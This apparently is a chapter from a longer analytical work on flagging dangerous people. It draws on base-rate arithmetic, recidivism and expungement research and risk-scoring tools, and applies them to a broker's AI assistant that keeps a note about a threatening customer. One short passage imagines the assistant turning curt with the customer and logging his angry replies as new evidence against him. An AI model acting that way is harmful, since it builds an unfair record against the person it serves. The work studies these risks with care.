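Even a very good test will mostly flag harmless people if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These numbers are invented, and a real test would probably be less accurate. Among a million users, the test would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones, along with 9,999 harmless ones.

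| | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

There are about 111 false flags for each true one, so a flagged user has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous. That is roughly 90 times the chance for a user picked at random, which makes the flag very informative even though it is nearly always wrong.

Acting on such a flag is justified only if the benefit in one true case outweighs the harm in 111 false ones. Withholding some details about weapons probably passes this test. A polite visit from a police officer might pass if it reliably stopped attacks, but it doesn't. Locking up 111 innocent people for 54 days each is plainly unacceptable.

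Human review makes a confirmed flag more likely to be correct. If reviewers were as accurate as the first test, and made their mistakes independently of it, they would confirm 81 of the 90 true flags and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. About 45% of confirmed flags would then be correct, but the two stages together would miss 19 dangerous people instead of 10. Real reviewers would do worse, because they read the same messages as the automated system and the same things can mislead them, such as a short story written in the first person.

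Permanent flags make the problem worse because the test's mistakes accumulate. Suppose an operator runs the test on everyone once a month and never removes a flag. If errors are independent from month to month, 11% of harmless users will have a flag after a year, and 70% after ten years. If each flag lapsed after a month, the figure would stay at 1%. In practice, errors tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime writers, so the ten-year figure would be lower than 70%. But mistakes would still accumulate, even if dangerous people stayed dangerous for life. In fact, risk usually declines with time, which makes old flags even less reliable.

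A flag is much more likely to be right when an operator looks only at people who have done something specific. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who make an explicit threat would carry it out. The same test, applied to 10,000 such people, would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 99. Dorn belongs in this group, since the broker has his threat in writing. Most people who write such things may still never act on them, but a flag on Dorn has a far better basis than one from screening everybody.

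### Patterns without access to the messages

Looking for patterns over time normally requires keeping the messages, but under *Zero Data Retention*, OpenAI does not keep the prompts and responses of certain business customers who build on its models. Its safety systems for these customers have judged each interaction separately, so they cannot detect a pattern that spans, for example, one interaction on Monday and another on Thursday.

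OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) previews a way around this called Private Safety Processing. The messages stay on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form with keys that only the customer controls. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions. When they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but none of the text, and can use that information to decide on enforcement. The customer gets the full alert, can investigate it, and may share messages with OpenAI in an appeal. Early customers were testing the system in August, and OpenAI planned to start rolling it out more widely in September.

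The plan protects confidential data from OpenAI's staff, which matters to a hospital or a law firm. But the customer still holds the history, so Zero Data Retention does not mean that no record exists. The plan also removes a safeguard. OpenAI argues for human review because automated systems can miss intent and nuance, but its staff cannot read the context under this plan unless the customer shares it. Someone has to read that context because there are 111 false flags for each true one.

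The customer would do that job. If the broker's assistant ran on such a service, an alert about Dorn's message would go to the broker, whose manager could look up the refused claim and perhaps call Dorn. This might well work better than review by a stranger. But the right to appeal belongs to the broker, as OpenAI's customer. Dorn has no account with OpenAI and might never learn that his message had triggered an alert.

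### Flags on hospital records

Hospitals have flagged violent patients for decades. Like the broker, hospital staff are dealing with a known person they expect to return. *Hospital Violence Reduction Among High-Risk Patients* (Drummond et al., 1989) describes a programme at the veterans' hospital in Portland, Oregon, which put a computer flag on the records of a small group of repeatedly violent patients so that staff could prepare before seeing them. Violent incidents involving these patients fell by about 90%.

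This is the most encouraging result for person flags, but the study's design was weak. It compared the same patients before and after flagging, with no similar unflagged group. The hospital had chosen these patients because they had recently been at their worst, and people chosen this way tend to improve whatever anyone does, an effect called regression to the mean. The flagged patients also came to the hospital less often afterwards. Fewer visits mean fewer chances for violence but also less medical care, and some patients may have stayed away because they felt unwelcome. The flags may well have helped, but the study can't establish by how much, and the fall of nine tenths is too large to use as a forecast.

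Agarwal and colleagues (2023) later found that Black patients in an American city's emergency departments were more likely than white patients to have a behavioural flag on their records. The difference does not by itself prove that any particular flag was unfair. But these flags start with a staff member's judgement that someone's behaviour was threatening, and people may judge the same raised voice differently depending on who raised it. A flag can also lead to events that seem to confirm it. A nurse who expects trouble may call security early, the patient may object, and staff may then record the objection as a second incident.

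An agent could produce the same loop faster. If the June note makes the assistant curt with Dorn, he may write back angrily, and the assistant may save his reply as further evidence. After a few rounds the file would look like a history of aggression, although the assistant's own curtness would have provoked much of it.

The broker can guard against this by controlling what the flag contains and what it changes. The flag should quote Dorn's message, with the date and the refused claim that prompted it, and leave out the word "violent". The manager should approve the flag and any later addition, so that the assistant cannot build a case against a customer by itself. The flag should affect only requests related to the message. The assistant should answer Dorn's questions about his premium as usual, but if he asks whether the receptionist works on Fridays, it should pass the question to the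 manager with the June message attached.

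## How quickly a record of harm stops predicting harm

In three years the assistant may still be passing Paul Dorn's questions to the manager because of one message he wrote in June. Whether that is justified depends partly on how well the message still predicts his behaviour. Nobody has published a study of what people do after they threaten somebody through an AI agent. The closest evidence is from criminologists who have followed large groups of people for decades after an arrest or conviction, often to find out how long an old record should matter to an employer. They have found that the risk of a new offence falls steeply in the first few years. *Evaluating the Impact of “Old” Criminal Conviction Decision Guidelines on Subsequent Employment* summarises the main studies as showing that, after an average of seven to ten years without a new arrest or conviction, people with a record are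 about as likely to be arrested or convicted as people without one.

### Measuring the risk that remains

*Recidivism* is a return to crime after an earlier offence. Researchers cannot see every crime, so they count new arrests, convictions or prison terms. A recidivism rate is the share of a group who have one of these within a set period. *Resetting the Record* (2024), a brief for employers from the American research organisation RAND, reports that about 75% of people with a first conviction in North Carolina had no second one within ten years. Their ten-year recidivism rate was about 25%.

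That figure describes people on the day of their conviction. An employer usually meets them years later and knows that they have stayed out of trouble since. The useful number is then the *hazard rate*, the chance of a new offence in the next period, given none so far:

hazard in year *t* = people with a new arrest in year *t* ÷ people with no new arrest before year *t*

Suppose police rearrest 200 of 1,000 people in the first year, 80 more in the second and 36 more in the third. The hazard is 20% in the first year, 10% in the second (80 of the remaining 800) and 5% in the third (36 of 720). The three-year recidivism rate is almost 32%, but that rate does not apply to someone who has already gone three years without being rearrested.

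*Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (Blumstein and Nakamura, 2009) cites the example of 962 people convicted of felonies in Essex County, New Jersey, in the 1970s. About 70% had a new arrest during more than 20 years of follow-up. Of those who stayed clean for the first ten years, only 3.3% had a new conviction in the next ten. Comparing these figures exaggerates the drop in risk, because convictions are rarer than arrests, but it is still very large.

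### How long people take to resemble their peers

In 2006, Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway asked whether people with an old record ever become as low a risk as people with none. They used the Second Philadelphia Birth Cohort Study, which follows people born in the same year whether or not they got into trouble, so they could compare the two groups. According to *Megan Kurlychek*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile of the lead researcher, the groups' risks became similar after six to seven years but did not match. The same team then studied police contacts among people born in 1942 in Racine, Wisconsin. In *Enduring risk?* (2007), they reported little to no difference in risk between people whose last record was many years old and people with no record.

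Studies like these include few people who have a record and then stay clean for a long time. A small study can miss a real difference, so the Racine result is weaker evidence of equal risk than it sounds. Blumstein and Nakamura avoided this problem by studying a much larger group, the more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest was in New York State in 1980. They used records covering the next 27 years to find when the hazard fell to the arrest rate of all New Yorkers of the same age. The table shows how many clean years this took.

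| First arrest for | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The waits are short partly because the comparison is lenient. When the two rates met, the chance of a new arrest was still about 10% a year. "All New Yorkers" includes people who were committing crimes, and the researchers divided the number of arrests by the number of people, so somebody with five arrests counted five times. A typical New Yorker of that age had a much lower chance of being arrested.

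Blumstein and Nakamura therefore also compared people with a record to people who had never been arrested. Even at 16, the age of highest risk, fewer than 3% of the never-arrested group got a first arrest in a year. The risk for people with a record came close to this group's risk but stayed above it, even after 20 years. The waiting time therefore depends on how much extra risk an employer will accept. If the employer accepts five extra percentage points a year, an 18-year-old first arrested for a property crime needs 4.8 years without another arrest, and one first arrested for a violent crime needs 8.0. That is a generous allowance, because the employer would be accepting people more than twice as likely to be arrested as the comparison group.

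These figures might have applied only to New York in 1980. In *Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2012) repeated the work with people first arrested there in 1985 and 1990, and with groups from Florida and Illinois. This time they measured how long the yearly chance of a new arrest took to fall below two fixed levels. The ranges cover all the years and states.

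| First offence | Below 10% a year | Below 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | 4–7 years | 11–15 years |
| Drugs | 4 years | 10–14 years |
| Property | 3–4 years | 8–11 years |

The groups differed most in the first few years and then grew more alike, even though crime rose and fell sharply over the period. Because the pattern held through those changes, it is more likely to hold elsewhere. The number of years it takes is less certain. New York's records missed arrests in other states, for instance, so the true number is somewhat higher.

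All these people were at their first adult arrest. Longer records stay predictive for longer, as Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland (2011) found among people convicted in the Netherlands. Young first offenders came to resemble people without convictions after about ten years, and older ones much sooner. People with extensive records took more than 20 years or never did.

### Resetting the estimate

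Most background checks use an estimate that is already out of date. Tools from the criminal justice system predict what a person will do after a conviction or a release from prison, but an employer may be deciding ten years later. *Providing Another Chance* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) proposes a *reset principle*, under which anyone who uses a record should estimate the risk as of the day of the check. The RAND team built a model that does this, using the convictions of more than a million people in North Carolina. After enough time without a new conviction, even the people who started with the highest risk looked similar to those who had started with the lowest. This is compatible with the Dutch result, because the low-risk people in North Carolina also had convictions.

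The best predictor in RAND's work is the time since the last conviction, followed by age and the number of convictions. RAND concludes that the type of crime adds little once an employer knows those three. Blumstein and Nakamura's tables only partly support this, since people arrested for violence took clearly longer to reach the same level of risk. Their later study also found that a violent first offence made a violent second one more likely, though the link weakened with time. An office worried about violence should therefore still consider what the person did, especially in the first years.

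RAND found that most people with a conviction never get another, while US government statistics show that most people released from prison in a given year are later convicted again. The findings differ because the government statistics count releases instead of people. Suppose that over a decade ten people go to prison once each and two people go five times each. Only two of the 12 people return (17%), but eight of the 20 releases are followed by a return (40%). An AI company would similarly overestimate the risk from a typical user if it studied its incidents without grouping them by user.

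Age complicates any fixed waiting period. *Redeemed Compared to Whom?* points out that 25-year-olds without a record are riskier than 30-year-olds without one. An employer that insists on ten clean years may therefore turn away an older applicant with a record and hire a younger one who has no record but is more likely to be arrested. A statistical model can take age into account. In *Safe to Hire*, Chase, Bushway and colleagues (2026) built the newest one from records in seven states between 1992 and 2021. It predicted new offences better than some existing methods, but the researchers report that problems of fairness and practical use remain.

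### Why risk falls with clean time

A group's risk can fall even if nobody in it changes. Suppose a share *p* of a group are still active offenders and the rest have stopped for good. Each active person offends at random, on average *k* times a year.

To find the chance that an active person stays clean for *t* years, divide the time into *n* short intervals. The chance of an offence in each is about *kt*/*n*, so the chance of none in any of them is (1 − *kt*/*n*) multiplied by itself *n* times. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−*kt*). After *t* years, the people with a clean record therefore include a share *p*·exp(−*kt*) of the original group who are still active, and a share 1 − *p* who have stopped. The active share among them is:

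*p*·exp(−*kt*) / (*p*·exp(−*kt*) + 1 − *p*)

The table uses *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.5, so half the group is active, and each active member offends once every two years on average.

| Clean years | Share still active | Chance of an offence in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 27% | 11% |
| 4 | 12% | 5% |
| 7 | 3% | 1% |

The risk falls because active people leave the clean group when they offend, at a rate that depends on *k*. If active people offend only once in ten years, a third of the clean group is still active after seven years, compared with 3% in the table. A long quiet period is therefore much stronger evidence that someone has stopped if they would otherwise have offended often.

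Undetected offences have the same effect. If active offenders commit an offence every two years but the police record only one in five, the recorded rate is again once in ten years, and a third of those with no new offence on record after seven years are still active. Years without a recorded offence are strong evidence that someone has stopped only if a new offence would probably have been detected.

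The formula also leaves out that people change. In *Long-term crime desistance and recidivism patterns*, Kurlychek, Bushway and Brame distinguish offenders who stop all at once from those whose rate of offending declines gradually. Their 18-year follow-up of people from Essex County included both kinds, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. Blumstein and Nakamura suggest that sorting and change both occur, with the people most inclined to offend doing so quickly and leaving the clean group, and years without an arrest then strengthening the commitment of those who remain to avoiding crime. Some people who seemed to have stopped will also start again, so the real risk does not fall to zero, contrary to what the formula implies.

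### What scoring tools achieve

Courts and parole boards use more elaborate predictions than a count of clean years. One of the best-known tools is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial program that gives defendants a risk score. It had assessed more than a million people by 2018, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

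*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS's predictions with those of 400 people recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and guessed whether each would commit another crime within two years. On average, the participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Dressel and Farid also built a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and it did almost exactly as well as COMPAS. These results are unimpressive because 48% of defendants were rearrested in a version of the data that other researchers later used, so predicting "no" every time would have been right 52% of the time.

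The replies focused on the comparison between people and software. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected that the participants had an unfair advantage because they saw only a few relevant facts, learned after each guess whether it was right, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. A judge has to pick the relevant facts out of a thick file and seldom learns what happened next. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that its risk score uses six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had reported. It also suspected that they had built and tested their two-fact formula on the same data, which can make a formula look more accurate than it is. Complicated models carry that risk, but a formula with two inputs can't fit many of the quirks of a large dataset.

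Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. With the original data and feedback, people were right in 64% of cases and COMPAS in 65%. On three other sets of cases, software predicted more accurately than people, and the gap was wider when people got no feedback. In one set, 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime. COMPAS was right in 89% of these cases, people with feedback in 83%, and people without it in 60%. Participants overestimated the danger even though they knew the true rate.

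Predicting that nobody will be violent would also score 89%, so the 89% is less of an achievement than it seems. When the event is rare, ranking people by risk is a better test. In another set, where 9% of people returned to prison, the researchers gave participants detailed descriptions but no feedback. The half of the cases that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, hardly better than the 50% expected from chance. The share was 74% for an established scoring tool and 80% for the researchers' own statistical model.

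Complex models do not necessarily predict reoffending better than simple ones. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) cites work on several datasets in which simple models based on age and past crimes were as accurate as opaque ones. It adds that typing errors are harder to find in a complicated score, and may have led courts to release the wrong people. *Is your model predicting the past?* (2022) finds that previous convictions alone seem to account for all of COMPAS's predictive power. The Broward County data have well-known flaws, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Still, the broker would probably gain little from buying a sophisticated risk score for Dorn, because most of the useful information is his age, whether he has done this before, and how long ago.

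### Arrests measure policing as well as conduct

A formula trained on arrests predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol and which offences they pursue as well as on what people do. Blumstein and Nakamura report that American drug arrests almost tripled between 1980 and 1997 as law enforcement shifted attention and money to drugs. Someone whose drug use never changed would have been more likely to be arrested in 1989 than in 1980. In the late 1980s, Black Americans were arrested for drugs at four to five times the rate of white Americans.

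*Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (Bushway and colleagues, 2022) recommends that researchers use convictions instead of arrests. A conviction requires more proof, so this removes many false accusations. But courts can convict only people who have come to police attention, and courts differ from one another. Of the people aged 19 to 30 in Blumstein and Nakamura's 1980 groups, 59% had a recorded conviction in New York and only 19% in Illinois, although the outcome was unknown for many in Illinois.

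The same problem underlies the dispute over whether COMPAS is racially biased. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated as higher risk. Holsinger and colleagues answer that a score that is equally reliable for two groups with different rearrest rates must, mathematically, have unequal error rates.

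They are right about the arithmetic. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and a score for which 60% of "high risk" people and 20% of "low risk" people are rearrested in both groups. If 60 people in the first group are rated high risk, 56 people in that group will not be rearrested, and 24 of those 56 (43%) will have been rated high risk. If only 20 people in the second group are rated high risk, the figure is eight out of 72, or 11%. But this assumes that rearrest means the same thing in both groups. If the police arrest people in one group more readily for the same conduct, the score can predict arrests equally well in both groups and still exaggerate how dangerous that group is.

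An agent's records have a similar weakness. If the assistant reads Dorn's messages more suspiciously than other people's, it will restart his clean time over remarks it would have ignored from anyone else.

### From convictions to warning signs

Dorn has not been convicted of anything, and no court has examined his message or heard his side. People like him are probably far less likely to hurt someone than convicted people are to offend again. The criminologists also counted almost any new arrest, whereas the broker mainly fears an attack on the staff, which is rare. It would therefore be wrong to keep the June note for 11 to 15 years just because Blumstein and Nakamura's table gives that range for "violent" offenses.

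A hazard curve for users' warning signs would be much more relevant, but nobody has published one. A large chatbot company could estimate one by taking accounts with one warning sign and calculating, each month, how many of those still without a second sign produced one. It would also need to compare them with similar accounts that had no warning signs. The curve would still measure threatening messages rather than violence, most of which the company can't see. People can also open new accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, and the old account then shows no further warning signs.

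Time without an offence also counts only when the person had the opportunity to offend. Blumstein and Nakamura note that people in prison are not at risk of a new arrest until they get out, so researchers should subtract the time spent there. For the same reason, a year without threats from a banned account is evidence of nothing. If Dorn doesn't write to the office for a year, the office learns very little about how he would behave towards it now.

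We can adapt the clean-time formula to this case by counting contacts instead of years. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the customers who send one abusive message are habitually abusive, and that one in five of those customers' messages is abusive. The chance that a habitually abusive customer sends ten polite messages in a row is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. After ten polite messages from Dorn, the chance that he is habitually abusive falls from 50% to about 10%.

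That is good evidence about his manners but much weaker evidence about whether he will become violent. If he would become dangerous only when the insurer refused another claim, ten polite messages about his premium would not show that he is safe. The manager might reasonably stop reviewing his questions about opening hours but still want to see the June message if the insurer refuses another claim.

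The reset principle applies well to AI memory. A note that reads "Dorn threatened staff" describes the risk as it stood in June, even if the assistant reads it much later. The memory system should add to the date of the threat how many times Dorn has been in contact since and whether anything similar has happened. The assistant could then tell an isolated threat followed by three years of normal dealings from a threat made last week. Criminology gives good reason to expect the risk to differ greatly between those two cases, though it cannot supply the exact rate.

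### When a new model takes over

The March note records the assistant's own mistake, and here the comparison with people fails for a different reason. People may settle down as they grow older, but an assistant with the same model, instructions and memory will be just as prone to accept a wrong address after five years without another such mistake as it was in March. Those years may only mean that the mail program rarely suggested a wrong address.

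The broker's supplier may then replace the model, while the assistant keeps its name, tools and memory. If the old model was careless about addresses and the new one is not, the March note is immediately out of date as evidence about the assistant. But if the trouble came from the mail program's suggestions, or from an instruction to answer clients as fast as possible, the problem will remain with the new model. Both kinds of cause can be present at once, as in Anthropic's security tests, where the set-up was faulty and the models were reckless. A new model can also have faults of its own that the old records don't cover.

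The broker doesn't have to wait years to find out, because the supplier can test software in a way that nobody could test a person. It can recreate the March situation with invented clients and run the new model through it many times. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of *n* runs without an error is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For 300 runs, that chance is below 5% if *r* is above 1%. So after 300 clean runs, the supplier can be fairly confident that the new model makes this mistake less than once in 100 such situations.

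The result would apply only to situations like those tested, so the runs should vary the names, the documents and the wording of the request, and use the office's real mail program with its suggestions switched on. The new model could pass a test on a simplified substitute and still be prone to the original mistake in the real program.

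## What happens to people when records are kept or sealed

The note about Paul Dorn may protect the receptionist, but it may also make him wait longer for answers or lead the broker to turn away his business. Deleting the note later may not make up for that. Economists and sociologists have studied this problem with criminal records, which American employers and landlords often check long after a sentence ends. They have measured how much people lose because of a record, and found that when the record disappears, people usually recover much less of that loss than reformers hoped.

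### How a record closes doors

An employer sees a record, takes one act as a sign of general character, and turns the applicant down. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, and the Future of Criminal Justice* (2026) describes how a judgment about someone's risk of crime can become a belief that they are unreliable, which then affects decisions about housing or credit that have little to do with the offence. Being denied work is especially harmful because steady work is one of the strongest predictors that a person will stop offending, so an employer who rejects an applicant for safety reasons may make the public slightly less safe.

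It is hard to prove that a criminal record itself keeps people from finding work, because many people with convictions have other problems, such as addiction, that would make it difficult anyway. Pager (2003), in *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, avoided this problem by giving invented records to people who had none.

Pager recruited four male college students in Milwaukee, two white and two Black, and paired them by race. Both members of a pair applied for the same entry-level jobs, a day apart, with equivalent work experience. One member of each pair reported having served 18 months in prison for a drug felony. The two swapped roles every week to even out differences in looks or charm. The white pair applied to 150 employers and the Black pair to 200. The table shows how many applications led to a callback or an immediate job offer.

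| | No record | Criminal record |
|---|---|---|
| White testers | 34% | 17% |
| Black testers | 14% | 5% |

The record halved the white testers' chances and cut the Black testers' chances by nearly two thirds, but the sample was too small to establish that the effect differs by race. Few employers looked beyond the application. About three quarters of them asked about convictions on the form, but only four of the 350 checked references. Some employers were more willing to hire people with records, including an owner who liked to hire people just out of prison because they worked hard.

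The experiment covered one city, one kind of crime and the first stage of hiring. The testers also claimed to have left prison recently, so the results don't show how long the penalty lasts.

An accusation can be enough to put employers off. Pager describes a 1962 experiment in which employers were less willing to consider a man acquitted of assault, even when he enclosed a letter from the judge confirming the acquittal. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, asked 505 people with recent hiring experience about a well-qualified applicant with a criminal charge. Half would not hire someone charged with misdemeanor drug possession in the past year, even without a conviction. This is discouraging for Dorn, because his file contains only an accusation and no court will ever acquit him.

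The same researchers linked court records to tax records in several states. After a first misdemeanor charge that did not lead to a conviction, the share of people with a job fell by about six percentage points and was still that much lower six years later. After a first felony conviction, it fell by 10 to 20 points. Addiction or illness may explain part of these drops, because either can lead to both a criminal charge and job loss. But Pager's testers had neither addiction nor illness, and employers still turned them away.

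### People who ask for a clean record

If a criminal record holds people back, removing it should help them. Most American states offer *expungement*, a legal process that destroys or seals a criminal record, though its effects vary by state. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2020) studied the process in Michigan. Under the law it examined, people with a single conviction could apply after five years without another. The state gave the researchers data on the sealed cases, which is normally unavailable.

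In Michigan, only 6.5% of eligible people obtained an expungement within five years of becoming eligible. In an article for the Cato Institute, Prescott and Starr report that 4.2% of those who received one had a new conviction within five years, and that police arrested this group less often than the average Michigan adult. These low rates were to be expected, since the group had already stayed out of trouble for at least five years. The rates don't show that expungement prevents crime, but they suggest that the public lost little protection when the state hid these records.

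Within a year of an expungement, people's wages were more than 22% higher than expected from their earlier path, mainly because people with little or no work found work. The chance of having a job rose by 13%.

These people chose whether and when to apply, which makes the effect of expungement hard to measure. Somebody who has just decided to find a better job may apply for an expungement and for twenty jobs in the same month, and the results of the job applications then look like an effect of the expungement. People in Michigan were also especially likely to seek expungement after losing a job or part of their wages. Many would have recovered without it, through the same regression to the mean that makes the results of the Portland hospital flags hard to interpret.

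Prescott and Starr have two good replies to the objection that people who manage to get an expungement would have done well anyway. First, the improvement began when people received the expungement, not when they applied three to six months earlier. Second, people who applied almost as soon as the law allowed gained nearly as much as the others, even though they probably applied then because a waiting period had ended, not because of a recent setback. These findings make it more likely that expungement helped, but they can't rule out the objection.

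A better test would clear people's records in an arbitrary order, without asking them first. San Joaquin County in California came close. In 2014 the state's voters passed Proposition 47, which turned some theft and drug felonies into misdemeanors and allowed courts to reduce old convictions in the same way. The county's public defender filed petitions for thousands of people who had not requested them, largely in order of the first letter of their surnames. *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023) treats this order as almost random, because a person's surname has little to do with their chances of finding work.

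Employment did not detectably change among the 4,967 people whose reductions the office initiated. At 90% confidence, the data rule out a rise of more than 3.6 percentage points, or about 10%, in the year of the reduction.

The other 655 people had probably asked for their reductions, and their employment rose by 12%, much like the increase in Michigan. But it had started to rise the year before, when the felony was still on their records. Employment rose similarly among those whose convictions were more than seven years old, even though California already kept such convictions off many background checks. The reduction can hardly have caused the early rise or the one among people with older convictions. So people who ask for relief seem to be those whose working lives are already improving, and the Michigan gains probably overstate the effect of relief for the same reason.

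Perhaps the others didn't benefit because they didn't know about the reduction. To test this, the public defender's office tried to notify a random half of about 9,000 people by telephone, letter, email or text message. Their employment was no better than the other half's. The office could confirm reaching only about a quarter of the people it tried to notify, which weakens this evidence.

Nearly all the convictions in San Joaquin County were also old, and the reductions left a misdemeanor on each record. An employer who rejects anyone with a record would still have rejected these people.

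### Records that disappear without a request

The same team then looked at rules that can clear a background check completely. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act stops background-check companies from reporting most charges more than seven years old that did not lead to a conviction. Maryland applies the same limit to convictions when the job is low-paid. Pennsylvania's 2018 Clean Slate law automatically seals charges that did not lead to a conviction, and the state had sealed nearly 40 million records by 2024. *Leaving the Past Behind* (Dasgupta, Ghimire and Plum, 2025) studies a New Zealand law that automatically conceals the records of people who go seven years without a new conviction.

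| Rule | What employers no longer see | Age of the record | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Charges without a conviction | 7 years | None detected |
| Maryland | Charges and convictions | 7 years | None detected |
| Pennsylvania | Charges without a conviction | 5–6 years on average | None detected |
| New Zealand | Convictions | 7 years | None, but earnings of those in work rose 2% |

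The evidence on the federal rule is the most convincing. Agan and colleagues checked data from a large background-check company covering more than 11 million charges, and found none older than seven years that had not led to a conviction. The rule did hide those charges, yet employment did not rise. The Pennsylvania comparison is weaker. It compares young people whose records the state sealed immediately with others who had to wait because they owed court fines, and the pandemic began while the state was still sealing records.

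The first randomised trial of expungement came out in May 2026. Judges could not grant expungements at random, so researchers from the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School randomised legal help among 348 people in Kansas who wanted to clear old convictions. Roughly half got a legal-aid lawyer for the whole process, and the rest got self-help materials and the offer of a short consultation. According to *Study Exposes Complex Criminal Record Clearing Process* (2026), an episode of the lab's podcast Proof Over Precedent, 83% of the people with a lawyer had cleared a record within two years, compared with 9% of the others. The two groups were otherwise alike, so any later difference between them should come from the expungements.

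*The Final Stage Reentry Project* (2026) found that expungement made people more optimistic about getting a better job or home. But they did not apply for more jobs or homes, and their employment, housing, life satisfaction and reoffending rate did not measurably improve. The research team called the results "depressing".

The trial was too small to estimate income precisely, so a wage gain as large as Michigan's remains possible. The employment estimates were more precise. Proof Over Precedent's *Expungement Expectations vs. Reality in Employment* (2026) reports that the data rule out a fall in unemployment of 4.5 percentage points or more. Most participants already had jobs, so a 13% rise in employment, as in Michigan, would have been a rise of at least six percentage points in the trial.

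A few people can also gain much more than the average. Marilyn Harp, who used to run Kansas Legal Services, mentions a nursing assistant whose record prevents her from getting the certificate she needs to give patients their medication. Expunging the record could get the assistant a better job straight away.

### Why late relief does so little

Agan and colleagues think that criminal records do lasting harm to people's careers. Someone who loses a job after a criminal charge may be out of work for months, then take whatever is available. After a first charge without a conviction, people were less likely to work in finance or health care and more likely to work for temporary agencies or in restaurants. Years later, when the charge no longer appears on a background check, the person's CV still shows the gap and the short jobs, and an employer may reject them for that history.

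Part of the explanation may be that employers already ignore old records, so hiding them changes nothing. In the survey, at most a quarter of respondents would turn down an applicant because of a seven-year-old charge without a conviction. But if that were the full explanation, people would find work again as their records aged, and in the tax data, many did not. The scarring account fits the evidence better than the alternatives, though nobody has followed individual applicants closely enough to prove it.

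It is unclear how quickly this scarring happens. In San Joaquin County, people whose felonies were less than four years old seemed to benefit from a reduction, though there were few of them. In Pennsylvania, there was no benefit even for charges only about 18 months old. The pandemic may partly explain the discrepancy. Agan and colleagues cite two medical debt experiments that fit the scarring account. In one, cancelling debts more than a year old did not improve people's finances or mental health. In the other, relief before patients left hospital led them to use more health care.

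Evidence on reoffending also favours acting early. According to Agan and colleagues, earlier research found that a first misdemeanor charge causes a large increase in later offending among people whom prosecutors might easily have let go. Most of the research on preventing this concerns *diversion*, in which a person completes a programme instead of going through the courts. *The efficacy of prosecutor-led, adult diversion for misdemeanor offenses* found that one such programme reduced reconvictions, mainly among younger defendants. *Criminal records versus rehabilitation and expungement* (2024) describes a randomised trial that offered people who had committed low-harm offences a clean record if they completed a rehabilitation programme. The researchers found less crime only after adjusting for who completed it. Both programmes changed more than the record, so the reductions can't be attributed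 to the record alone. The Kansas trial changed only the record, years later, and did not affect reoffending.

The diversion study also found that the programme drew in people whose cases the court would normally have dismissed. Operators of AI agents would probably also flag more people if they had a milder kind of flag, because it would be easier to justify.

Sealing a record early deprives employers of useful information. In data from Bexar County, Texas, a recent record strongly predicted another one within five years, even if the first had not led to a conviction. A record is therefore most useful to an employer in the same period in which it does lasting damage to the person. Waiting to seal it until the risk has fallen protects the employer well, but by then most of that damage may already be done.

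### When the gatekeeper checks only the record

Gig work, such as driving or delivering food through an app, did become more common after records disappeared. In San Joaquin County, the share of people doing it rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 0.2%, and it rose by the same amount in the study of the seven-year rules. That is four extra people in every thousand, so the increase did little for the group as a whole and matters more as evidence about how scars work.

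Most gig platforms don't interview applicants or ask about their work history. They run a background check and admit people who pass. Uber, for example, typically rejects drivers with felony convictions but accepts those whose felonies were reduced to misdemeanors under Proposition 47. An applicant with a five-year gap in employment can start work if the check is clean. This fits the view that damaging work histories keep people out of other jobs.

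In the seven-year study, the increase came mainly from people with convictions, and it was about as large in states where background-check companies may report convictions forever as in Maryland. Agan and colleagues suspect that the platforms have a seven-year rule of their own. If so, many of these people got work because the platforms stopped considering their records after seven years, even though no law had hidden them.

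The broker's assistant is more like a gig platform than a Milwaukee employer. If the June note is all that distinguishes Dorn from other customers, he will get ordinary treatment again as soon as the assistant stops using it. But software also applies a record more rigidly than people do. Pager's testers occasionally met an owner who was happy to hire someone just out of prison, but a program that rejects every applicant with a felony will never make that exception. A flag therefore probably does more harm, and ending its use more good, when software makes the decision alone.

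This holds only if the software considers nothing else. If the assistant also reads how long Dorn usually waits for a reply, how often his messages go to the manager, or that a colleague once declined to renew his policy, it has the equivalent of a CV. The effects of the flag will then still count against him after the flag is gone.

### Guessing what the record would have shown

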